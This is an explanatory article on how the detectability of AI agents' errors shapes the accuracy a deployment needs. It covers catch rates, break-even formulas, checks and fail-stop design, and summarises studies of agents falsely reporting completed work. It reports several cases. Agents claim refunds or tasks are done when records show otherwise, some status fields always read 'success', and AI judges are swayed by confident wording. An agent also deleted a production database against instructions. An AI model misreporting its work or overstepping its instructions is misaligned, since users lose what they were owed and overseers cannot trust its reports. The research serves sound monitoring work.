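# How error detectability shapes the reliability an AI agent deployment needs

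## What makes an agent's error silent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act as well as write. The model requests a tool call, such as a search for a booking or an instruction to a payment system. A surrounding program runs the call and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and do research. How accurate an agent must be before a company can sensibly rely on it depends partly on whether anyone notices its errors.

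Suppose an airline customer asks such an agent for a refund of $686, and the refund does not go through. The payment tool may crash, leaving an error message and an open request. The agent may say it cannot issue the refund and transfer the customer to a member of staff. Or it may say that $686 is on its way to the customer's card when the airline's database shows no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives this false confirmation as an example of how agents fail in customer service. The customer is $686 short in every case. After a crash or a refusal, somebody knows there is work left to do, and fixing the problem usually takes a retry or a few minutes of a clerk's time. After the false confirmation, the customer stops asking and the airline's staff see a closed case.

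Telling a false confirmation from a true one requires looking outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of messages and tool calls) from the outcome (the final state of the environment, such as what the database, files or accounts contain after the agent has finished). An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Engineers at Salesforce similarly advise verifying a refund by inspecting the billing system instead of rereading the chat.

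Some benchmarks check the end state automatically. In τ2-bench, for example, agents serve simulated customers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) explains that in the airline tasks, an agent scores only if the reservations database ends in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced and the customer has received every required fact. An agent that falsely reports a refund therefore earns nothing. A live deployment has no list of correct actions to replay, so people tend to take the agent's message as evidence of the end state.

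### Catch rate and detection delay

A silent error is a wrong result or action that nobody notices before someone relies on it. A visible failure, such as a crash, a refusal or an obviously wrong output, appears in time for someone to handle it. If a customer discovers from a card statement three weeks later that the $686 never arrived, the error was still silent, because the customer had already counted on the money.

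Two rates describe how often this happens. The error rate, *e*, is the share of an agent's attempted tasks that come out wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that someone notices before they do harm, given the checks actually in place. Together they give the share of all tasks that end in an uncaught error:

silent-error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 50 wrong, so *e* is 5%. Crashes, garbled replies and a clerk's spot checks reveal 40 of these errors in time, so *d* is 80%. The silent-error rate is then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, so ten customers have a problem that nobody is working on. A less accurate agent that got 100 requests wrong would have half the silent-error rate, 0.5%, if staff caught 95 of the errors. Which agent the airline should prefer depends on how much a caught error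 costs compared with an uncaught one.

Detection delay is the time between an error and the moment someone notices it. The best record of such delays comes from a single system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. In each incident, the system was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and Wu estimates that noticing one took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. Wu both built and ran the system, so the figures may not apply to a company with a larger staff. They also cover only failures that somebody eventually found, so the longest delays could be missing.

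An error counts as caught only if it is found before it does harm, so the catch rate depends on how quickly errors are found. A nightly comparison of refund messages with actual payments would find the missing $686 within a day. That is soon enough for a customer waiting for a card statement, but too late for one who spends the money the same evening. Running the comparison hourly would raise *d* without any change to the agent.

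### The same error, seen and unseen

Whether an agent's error is silent depends on who is looking and what check they use. Suppose an agent's monthly report gives total sales as $48,200 when the invoices add up to $42,800. A manager who reads the report finds the number plausible and doesn't notice the error. A reconciliation script that adds up the invoices and compares the sum with the report flags the same error on its first run.

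The catch rate is a property of the deployment, not the model. If a company with a reconciliation script lends its agent to a company without one, the agent's error rate on the same work doesn't change, but the catch rate falls. A vendor can measure the error rate at least roughly on a test set, but must know what the customer checks to measure the catch rate.

In research on automated code repair, whether a failure counts as silent depends on which checks it passes. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) checked, in order, whether each agent-produced repair parsed, whether it passed the available functional checks, including tests, whether a security scanner found a serious flaw, and whether a scoring rule rated the code as exploitable. They call a repair that fails either of the first two checks an "explicit failure". A repair that passes both but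 is flagged by the scanner or the scoring rule is a candidate silent failure, which a person then reviews because scanners raise false alarms.

In one of their cases, the agent had to repair code that built an operating-system command out of text from an outside user, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The repaired code parsed and passed the tests, because they contained only harmless input, but the scanner flagged it. The error is therefore silent for a team that relies only on tests, while a team that also runs the scanner before release would catch it, which requires another attempt at the repair.

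Checks on the end state can also miss errors. In the airline task that *AppSci-Bench* adapted, a language model judges whether the agent followed the airline's policies, but that judgment does not count toward the score, so an agent that broke a rule but produced the right database entry would pass. End-state checks can also raise false alarms. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ2-bench booking task as written after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. The catch rate accounts only for missed errors, but somebody also has to investigate each false alarm.

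A deployment can also have a check that catches nothing. In the 60-day failure in Wu's record, the operating system blocked a backup to an external drive for lack of permission. The same block applied to the diagnostic tools that Wu ran to find the cause, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis pipeline recorded as normal. Counting the checks in a deployment is therefore a poor way to estimate *d*, because a check is known to work only once it has caught something.

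### Wrong figures, faulty code and false claims

Silent errors in agents' work take many forms, but three are common enough, and different enough in what exposes them, to follow separately.

A wrong figure is an incorrect number or other value in the expected format. The agent may have miscalculated it, or a tool may have supplied it. *RITE* (2026), which tests how shopping agents cope with silent tool errors, adopts a criterion from earlier research: the tool's output fits the expected format, is wrong, and raises no exception (a program's signal that something has gone wrong). If a pricing tool returns $86 when the fare was $686, the output passes every format check. Finding the error requires getting the fare another way, such as from the original receipt.

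Faulty code can run without raising an error and still do the wrong thing, or do the right thing but leave a security hole. Specialists in program repair call a patch "plausible" when it compiles and passes all available tests, but plausible patches are often incorrect. To expose the fault, someone has to supply an input that triggers it or analyze the code for the flaw.

A false claim of a completed action, or false success, occurs when an agent says a task is complete but the state of the system shows that it is not. The $686 refund is an example. Advani separates false success from honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not do the task or passes it on. False success should be the easiest of the three kinds to expose, because a single lookup in the right database is enough, but it stays silent when nobody makes that lookup.

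A workflow's "completed" status can in effect be a false claim, as can a sentence written by a language model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of handling tool failures, including a workflow built with LangGraph, a framework in which developers lay out an agent's steps in advance. In 3 of 19 test scenarios, several tools failed in a combination that the workflow's design did not cover, and the workflow skipped a step but still reported that it had completed, with no crash, error or logged warning. Only an audit that compared the work done with the work required could reveal the skipped step.

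### Severity, reversibility and confidence

An error can be silent without being serious, or the reverse, though people often talk about silent errors as if they were simply the serious ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. That is about as severe as an error in office software gets, but it is hard to overlook because every program that depends on the database stops working. A one-cent shortfall in a refund, by contrast, is trivial but may never be noticed.

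Whether an error is silent is separate from whether it can be reversed. The missing $686 refund can go unnoticed for weeks, yet the airline can fix it in a minute by paying. An email that sends one passenger's itinerary to another may draw a complaint almost at once, but nobody can unsend it. Silence can still make an error harder to reverse, because it gives people time to build on the mistake. A wrong total is easy to correct on the day it enters a spreadsheet and much harder after three departments have based their budgets on it.

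An error's detectability is separate from the agent's confidence, though the two are easily confused. An agent can be entirely confident in code that does not compile, but the failure is visible the first time anyone runs it. An agent can also be unsure of a total and enter it in a ledger that has no place to record the doubt, where it looks like every other number. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent's confidence calibrated when it matches the success rate, so that tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time. Even then, about 20 in every 100 such tasks fail, and the score alone cannot be used to identify them. Confidence helps with detection only if it is lower for errors than for correct results and somebody acts on the difference.

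Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, covering consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of harm. None of them measures whether a person or a program outside the agent would notice a failure, so an airline could have all twelve scores and still not know its catch rate. Predictability comes closest, but it measures whether the agent can recognize that it is likely to fail.

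### Fail-stop processors and gray failure

Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced the same difficulty long before language models, and one solution was to make every failure detectable. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a design method on a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside it. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) adds that other processors must be able to detect the halt and read the failed processor's saved work from storage that the failure leaves intact. A crash in the refund task meets these requirements if the tool stops before it pays the wrong amount, an error message reports the stop, and the request is still there for someone to pick up.

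Schneider noted that real processors do not have these properties, so the paper shows how to approximate them. To tolerate one failure, two processors run the same program and three others each keep a copy of the stored data. The data changes only if both program processors request exactly the same change. If they disagree, the storage processors signal a halt and set a flag that any other processor can read. In general, tolerating *k* failures takes *k* + 1 copies of the program and 2*k* + 1 copies of the storage. With more than *k* failures, the guarantee no longer holds. No finite amount of hardware removes that limit, because enough failures could disable all the error detection.

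The scheme also assumes that the copies fail independently, but two agents built on the same language model may not. Bai and colleagues found similar insecure code across seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and suggested that the shared model, prompts or tasks might be responsible. If both copies make the same mistake, no disagreement triggers a halt.

Even ordinary hardware does not always stop when it fails. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported that most system software implicitly relies on fail-stop behavior, although some processors produce fleeting computational errors that manufacturing tests did not detect. The older term "fail-silent" can mislead here because it describes a machine that stops producing output after a fault, which is close to the opposite of a silent error.

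Huang and colleagues introduced the term "gray failure" in 2017 for a partial failure in a large cloud system that some parts of the system detect and others do not. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a typical case, in which an application responds catastrophically slowly while the infrastructure's monitoring shows a healthy machine. Huang and colleagues called this mismatch "differential observability". Whether an agent's error is silent likewise depends on the observer and the check, as when a manager misses a wrong total that a script catches.

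Wu describes a silent failure in an agent that saved notes on a finished task in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software reserved for control instructions. The software then kept prompting the model to answer with only an acknowledgment code, which the messaging gateway routinely stripped from outgoing messages. Users got no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed. In about 70% of Wu's incidents, a person discovered the problem by reading the system's output or noticing that it was missing. People are less likely to notice an internal error when a language model turns it into fluent, false text, a behavior Wu calls "fail-plausible", because the output looks reasonable.

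## How accurate must an agent be if its errors go unnoticed?

The accuracy an agent needs depends on what a correct task is worth, what an error costs and how many errors people catch. Suppose the airline gains $10, after paying to run the agent, whenever the agent handles a refund request correctly. An error that a clerk catches costs the airline a net $5, because the clerk spends $15 worth of time redoing the request, which still brings in the $10. An error that nobody catches costs an average of $200 in complaints, compensation and lost customers. These amounts are made up, but the method works with other amounts.

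### The break-even error rate

Let *V* be the value of a correct task and *L* the average loss from an error. An agent with error rate *e* gets a share 1 − *e* of its tasks right, so its average value per task is:

(1 − *e*) × *V* − *e* × *L*

Using the agent beats leaving the work undone if this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *e* gives *V* > *e* × (*V* + *L*), or:

*e* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

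The required accuracy is therefore *L* / (*V* + *L*). The catch rate, *d*, enters through *L*, which averages the cost of caught and uncaught errors:

*L* = *d* × $5 + (1 − *d*) × $200

If staff catch 90% of errors, *L* is $4.50 + $20.00, or $24.50. The error rate has to stay below 10/34.5, or 29%, so the agent must be at least 71% accurate.

| Share of errors caught | Average loss per error | Break-even error rate | Required accuracy |
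|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | $24.50 | 29% | 71% |
| 50% | $102.50 | 8.9% | 91% |
| 0% | $200.00 | 4.8% | 95% |

Raising the catch rate from zero to 50% lowers the required accuracy by only four percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 100% lowers it by 38. Uncaught errors are so expensive here that even a few of them make up most of the average cost of an error. At a catch rate of 90%, the one error in ten that goes uncaught accounts for $20 of the $24.50 average.

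An agent that is wrong two times in three can break even only because nobody would otherwise do the work. If a clerk could handle each request at a net gain of $4, the agent would have to average a net gain of more than $4 per request, and the condition would become *e* < (*V* − 4) / (*V* + *L*). The required accuracies would then rise to 60%, 83%, 95% and 97%.

By the same arithmetic, the airline should prefer the less accurate of the two agents compared earlier. Per 1,000 requests, the more accurate agent, with 40 caught errors and 10 uncaught, is worth $9,500 − $200 − $2,000, or $7,300. The less accurate one, with 95 caught and 5 uncaught, is worth $9,000 − $475 − $1,000, or $7,525. The more accurate agent becomes the better choice if an uncaught error costs less than $155.

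### A limit on silent errors

Some companies cannot put a price on an uncaught error, or have a contract or regulator that caps such errors whatever they cost. If the silent-error rate may not exceed a limit *b*, then *e* × (1 − *d*) must be at most *b*, which gives:

*e* ≤ *b* / (1 − *d*)

Suppose the limit is one unnoticed error per 1,000 tasks, or 0.1%. With no checks, the agent must be 99.9% accurate. If staff catch 90% of its errors, it needs to be only 99% accurate, and if they catch 99%, only 90% accurate. The required accuracy doesn't depend on the value of a correct task, so an agent can be profitable on average and still exceed the limit.

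Safety engineers use the same formula for hardware. The international standard IEC 61508 defines "diagnostic coverage" as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. Product documentation from the equipment maker Schneider Electric gives the rate of undetected dangerous failures as the total rate of dangerous failures times one minus the coverage. An agent deployment's catch rate is broader because it also includes errors that clerks notice.

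*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) applied a 1% limit on errors remaining after review to six kinds of document work common in regulated finance, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. The AI tools got about 95% to 96% of items right, so reviewers would need to catch roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the errors. When a tool gave no confidence level, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything and had to read all of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they had to read 49%, and the limit held on new cases in 17 of 20 setups. The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error in what they read, so reviewers who miss some would have to read more.

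### When a check pays for itself

A check saves money each time it turns an uncaught error into a caught one. If it costs *r* per task and catches a share *d* of errors that would otherwise escape, it pays for itself when:

*e* × *d* × (cost of an uncaught error − cost of a caught one) > *r*

For an agent with a 5% error rate, a check that catches 90% of errors saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $195, or $8.78, per task. For an agent with a 1% error rate, the same check saves $1.76. If the check costs $2, it is therefore worth paying for only with the less accurate agent. It breaks even at an error rate of about 1.1%.

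The $2 check also lets the airline use less accurate agents. It raises the break-even error rate to (10 − 2) / 34.5, or about 23%, which lowers the required accuracy from 95% to 77%.

At an error rate of 1%, dropping the check saves about 25 cents a task but leaves a silent-error rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit. So a company that looks only at average costs would remove the check that keeps it within the limit.

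If other checks are already in place, a new one should be valued only for the additional errors it catches. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive this rule for chains of agents that pass work along. A better check is worth its extra cost if that cost is less than the loss from an error multiplied by the chance that the incoming work is wrong, the gain in catch rate, and the chance that the next agent does not spoil the work anyway. For the airline's single agent with a 5% error rate, raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% is worth 49 cents a task.

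The cost *r* should include false alarms. If the check flags 5% of correct results and each false alarm costs $5 to investigate, that adds about 24 cents a task. The cost of the check itself depends on the work. Ahuja argues that an AI tool can be worth using even if every output is reviewed, as long as checking an output costs much less than producing it, as when a person compares an extracted fee with the source document. The tool saves little where checking takes nearly as long as making the judgment from scratch. *Sherlock* (2025), which compares ways of verifying agents' work, found that some expensive checks added little accuracy and that redundant checks could lower it by producing conflicting judgments.

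A check is also worthless if none of its results would change what happens next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent deciding whether to act on a premise that may be false. Suppose the premise is false 10% of the time, holding back costs $10, and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time. If acting on a false premise costs less than $20, the agent should act even when the check indicates that the premise is false. If it costs more than $820, the agent should hold back even when the check indicates that the premise is true, because there is still a 1.2% chance that it is false. The check can help only between those amounts. At $200, for example, it is worth up to $6.20.

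### Errors over ten steps

Many agents work in steps that build on one another. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of error and nobody checks, about 90% of runs (0.99¹⁰) finish without an error. If checks catch and repair nine in ten errors as they occur, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.1% per step, and about 99% of runs (0.999¹⁰) finish without one. Over 100 steps, the shares are about 37% without checks and 90% with them.

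A crash at step three stops the run before later steps can build on the error, but a silent error may become harder to see as the work continues. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, stays in an agent's working files. Later steps reuse the faulty data as if it were correct, so the final result can be internally consistent but wrong.

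The 100-step figure assumes that each error faces only one check. In Anand and Singh's model, every step checks the work it receives, so an error that escapes one check faces another at the next step. With a 1% error rate and a 90% catch rate, the share of corrupted work levels off at about 1.1%, however long the chain. With no checks, it climbs toward 100%. Anand and Singh prove these results for a simplified chain and confirm them in simulations of that chain, without real agents. The results also depend on each check having an independent 90% chance of catching an error, whereas a test that missed an error would probably miss it again if rerun.

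Checking less often than after every step can reduce the total work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the work required when an agent checks at intervals and redoes everything since the last successful check. Suppose a check is perfect and takes as much work as one step. At a 1% error rate, ten steps with a check after each take the equivalent of 20.2 steps, while ten steps with a single check at the end take 12.2. At a 10% error rate, the single check raises the total to 31.5 because so many runs have to start over, and checking every two steps takes only 18.5. The formula applies only if the agent can undo its work, since restarting a run does not reverse a payment it has already sent.

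Multiplying success rates also assumes that the error rate stays the same from step to step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this by asking language models to keep a running total of numbers from a table they were given. The models became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, so a model's own mistakes seem to make new ones more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

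Results from tasks of different lengths cannot easily show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably declines during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success-rate curves behind this conclusion cannot support it, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao analyzed runs published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and found evidence against a declining risk for five leading models in one data release. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. A company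 that needs the error rate for a 100-step task should therefore measure it on 100-step tasks.

### When the person checking decides how hard to look

The catch rate also depends on how much effort people put into checking, which is partly their own choice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. A worker who delegates also chooses how much effort, *s*, to spend verifying the result. The catch rate, φ(*s*), is zero with no effort and rises with more, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. Workers who are better at checking catch more for the same effort. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, and may get it wrong too.

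The net benefit of checking to the worker is the "verification surplus":

Φ(*s*) = *e* × *G* × φ(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *G* is what the worker expects to gain from redoing a failed task, and *C*(*s*) is the cost of the effort. This is the rule for when a check is worthwhile, except that the worker now chooses how thorough and expensive the check is. The worker picks the effort with the largest surplus, and chooses no effort if even a quick look costs more than it returns.

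The worker then compares delegation with working by hand. In the model, the gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the number of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either all of them or none. The worker therefore does every task by hand, delegates every task with checking, or delegates every task without checking, and a small change in circumstances can switch the worker directly from one option to another.

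In the paper's illustrative example, a worker gains slightly by delegating without checking, while the institution loses much more. The AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, minus 30% of the worker's effort. If the worker has little skill at checking (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a manual task takes 1.3 in effort, manual work is worth 3.2 to the worker and unchecked delegation 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand. If the effort rises to 1.5, manual work is worth only 3.0, and the worker delegates everything and checks nothing. The worker is then 0.1 better off than with manual work, but the institution gets 4.9 per task instead of about 7.1.

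The worker's choice harms the institution because the worker bears all of the effort cost but only part of the loss from an error. A more accurate AI can reduce the institution's payoff further. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker with the effort cost of 1.3 also switches to unchecked delegation, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.1 to 6.2. By contrast, a worker with a checking skill of 0.5 and an effort cost of 1.5 would delegate to the original AI and catch 44% of its errors, which raises the institution's payoff to 7.6.

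Huang and colleagues prove that the three regimes exist and that thresholds in the worker's abilities separate them, given diminishing returns to checking and rising costs of effort. They also prove that AI improves the institution's payoff only when the worker's checking skill is above a certain threshold. This second result also assumes that the institution has more at stake than the worker, after allowing for its share of the effort cost, and that better checkers catch more errors at the effort they choose. The locations of the thresholds, the size of the losses and, to some extent, the abruptness of the switch depend on the chosen numbers. Adding a cost that rises faster than the amount delegated leads some workers to delegate only part of their work and makes the switch smoother.

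The paper also fits the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, and the fit implies that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. The paper presents this as an illustration, and the fit excludes cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer.

An institution that can observe whether workers check could pay them to do so. In the paper's example, a small reward for checking expands the range of workers who check. But institutions are also tempted to skip checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while expert verification gets more expensive, which encourages companies to deploy agents unchecked and let hidden risks build up.

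### When the catch rate changes

The break-even formula treats *d* as fixed while *e* varies, but people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as an agent becomes more accurate. Suppose an agent improves from 95% to 99% accuracy while the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. The agent now makes a fifth as many errors, but the silent-error rate is still 0.5% (0.05 × 0.1 before, 0.01 × 0.5 after).

The delegation model gives one reason to expect workers to catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, even if they never get bored or complacent. When errors are rarer, checking for them brings less benefit. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 90%, the worker who caught 44% of errors does best to stop checking. The AI's error rate falls from 35% to 10%, but the silent-error rate only halves, from 20% to 10%.

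Automated checks can weaken too, especially if they rely on the same tools as the agent. Anand and Singh consider a cheap test that catches far fewer errors once a shared tool degrades, when nobody can directly observe the moment of degradation. In one version of their model, the best policy is to use the cheap test until the estimated chance of degradation passes a threshold, then switch to a more robust check. If the robust checks cost more than they save, the best policy after the threshold is to stop checking. Stopping minimizes the average cost, but it wouldn't work for a company with a strict limit on silent errors.

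### Rare large losses

If uncaught errors cost $200 on average, each might cost about $200, or 999 in 1,000 might cost $100 and the last one $100,100. In the second case, if the airline runs a trial and finds 50 uncaught errors, there is a 95% chance that none of them is the $100,100 kind. The airline would then estimate the average cost at $100 and conclude that an unchecked agent needs to be 91% accurate, when it needs to be 95% accurate. With a 93% accurate agent, the airline would expect to gain $2.30 per task but would lose $4.70 on average.

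Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that most of an agent's failures are commonly harmless and a few are catastrophic. Even a correct average loss may be a poor guide for a company that could not survive the largest loss. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since averaging could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate constraint, much as US aviation regulators set a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The airline could likewise use the break-even formula for ordinary refund errors and set a separate, much lower *b* for errors that could expose every customer's payment details.

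### Errors that occur together

The ten-step calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but the result does not depend much on that assumption. If each step still fails 1% of the time, the share of runs without errors ranges from 90%, when no run contains more than one error, to 99%, when all the errors fall in the same runs.

Dependence between checks matters much more. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors together catch 99%, so an agent that is only 90% accurate could meet the 0.1% limit on silent errors. If the second check misses everything the first misses, the combined catch rate stays at 90% and the agent must be 99% accurate. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

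A second copy of the same model may be a poor check on the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another and a program scored both. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened this link significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor made no further detectable difference. Some joint failures may be mistakes that the first agent passed on, so the 90% figure does not directly measure how well one copy would check another. If a checking copy shared its partner's failures to that extent, and both failed equally often, it would catch only about 5% of the errors, and the airline's agent would still need to be 95% accurate, as it would with no check.

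## How often do agents report work as done when it is not?

A company that relies on its agent's messages catches only the failures the agent admits. Advani counted how often agents did not admit their failures, using 9,876 customer-service runs from τ2-bench and 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps.

### Airline, retail and telecom tasks

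The τ2-bench runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,730 of them, the database did not end in the state the task required. Advani searched the agent's last message in each of these failed runs for phrases that assert completion, such as "successfully" or "you're all set", and for phrases that admit failure or hand the case over, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A run counted as a false success if the message contained only the first kind, as an honest failure if it contained only the second, and as ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

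The phrase search ignores which action a message refers to, so an agent that changed one of two bookings and truthfully reported that change could count as a false success. Still, when human reviewers labeled 200 of the runs, leaving out ambiguous ones, they agreed with the phrase search 91.5% of the time.

In the airline tasks, 45% of failures were false successes, in which the agent reported success when the database was wrong. Another 38% were honest failures and 17% were ambiguous. In retail, 47% to 48% of failures were false successes. About 22% of runs failed in each domain, so roughly one run in ten was a false success. If the agent also claimed completion in every successful airline run, about 11% of its completion claims in that domain were false.

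If the airline in the running example's only check is reading the agent's last message, its staff catch the honest failures and perhaps the ambiguous ones, so *d* is between 38% and 55%. At the costs assumed earlier, the agent then has to be 90% to 93% accurate to break even. The agents in the airline tasks were 78% accurate, so they would break even only if an uncaught error cost less than about $55 to $73, instead of $200.

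The share of failures that were false successes varied more between models than between airline and retail. It ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It was 30% to 35% for the two Claude models and 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. Even if the airline's staff caught every other kind of failure, an agent with GPT-5.2's share would need to be 75% accurate, and one with Qwen's share would need to be 94% accurate.

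In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can take actions and check whether the agent's fix worked, only 3% of failures were false successes. Advani treats the idea that agents make fewer false claims when somebody can check them as a hypothesis. The 3% amounts to 15 runs, and telecom is the only domain in the benchmark with such a customer. Telecom tasks also differ in other ways, such as involving repairs to a customer's device. A list of phrases about refunds and bookings may miss some claims about a repaired phone.

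The counting method alone could also produce the contrast, because Advani's labels depend on the last message. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work will say so, and the conversation will continue past the false claim. The customer's check would then raise the catch rate without making the agent any more honest.

### A status field that always reads "success"

In AppWorld, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani could compare that entry with the benchmark's own tests without relying on the agent's wording. Advani had to exclude two of the four agent designs because they recorded 2,602 successes and no failures, regardless of the outcome. Advani also excluded runs that ended without a status.

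That left 1,879 failed runs, and the agent wrote "success" in 75.8% of them. The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. These models are now old and failed often, so most of the success reports from the two remaining designs were false (1,425 of 2,014).

False success was more common where the work left less of a trace. It made up about 95% of these failures in tasks involving Spotify but 65% in those involving Amazon, where the agent usually has to place an order or make a payment. It was also more common on easy tasks (88%) than on hard ones (70%). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, while agents that admitted failure made 37.

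### Why AI judges missed the false claims

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model, an AI judge, read the transcript and decide whether the agent completed the task. Advani measured how well this works using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

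Advani tried five judges with five sets of instructions on the τ2-bench runs. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message, scored 0.64. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.58. Judges did not do much better when asked to work through a checklist or go turn by turn, or when given the task's full specification, including the expected actions. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

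The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave runs with completion phrases failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. When Advani paired failed runs that claimed success with failed runs that admitted failure, in 70% to 82% of pairs the judges gave the higher failure score to the run that admitted it.

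Advani also reports that judges scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, but that result is weak evidence of how well they spot failures. The test set contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The judges had to decide whether the agent completed its task, and since no run succeeded, the right answer was always no. Even a perfect judge would have had no reason to rank one group above the other, and would have scored about 0.5.

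Simple text classifiers did better on τ2-bench. They count the words and word pairs in a transcript, give more weight to rarer ones, and use a standard statistical model to turn the counts into a suspicion score. On tasks outside their training data, two of them scored 0.83 and 0.85, about the same as a neural network with 184 million parameters. One took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

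The labels come from phrases in the closing message, so a classifier that reads that message might just learn the phrases. Advani tested this by removing the closing message. On an easier test, in which the same tasks could appear in training, AUROC was 0.932 with the full transcript and 0.924 without the closing message, so the rest of the transcript must contain much of the same information. The classifiers depend on the vocabulary of their domain. When they were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail, or the reverse, their AUROC averaged 0.67 to 0.70. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one classifier to 0.83.

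A company would use such a classifier to choose which cases staff review. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes (its recall), and half of the flags were correct (its precision). In 1,000 runs with about 70 false successes, staff would review 100 cases, find 50 false successes and miss 20. At the airline's costs, the reviews would save money if each cost less than about $97. Flagging 20% of runs raised recall to 89% but lowered precision to 31%. Advani recommends checking the end state directly where more is at stake.

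On the same measure, the best judge found only 13% of false successes. Advani concludes that the classifier finds several times as many for the same amount of human review, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The judge's test set contained about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, so flagging 10% of those 200 runs could reveal at most 20 of the 95, or 21%. The classifier's figures fit a set with about 7% false successes, where flagging 10% is enough to find them all. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and the classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

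### Clean endings and wrong records

A failed run can look finished even to someone who watches the agent's tool calls. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox-bench, a set of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for office staff. An agent talks to a simulated user and works on its own copy of a company's records. A program then compares the final records with the required ones and fails the run if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. In 30 tasks, the agent's final message must also meet set requirements.

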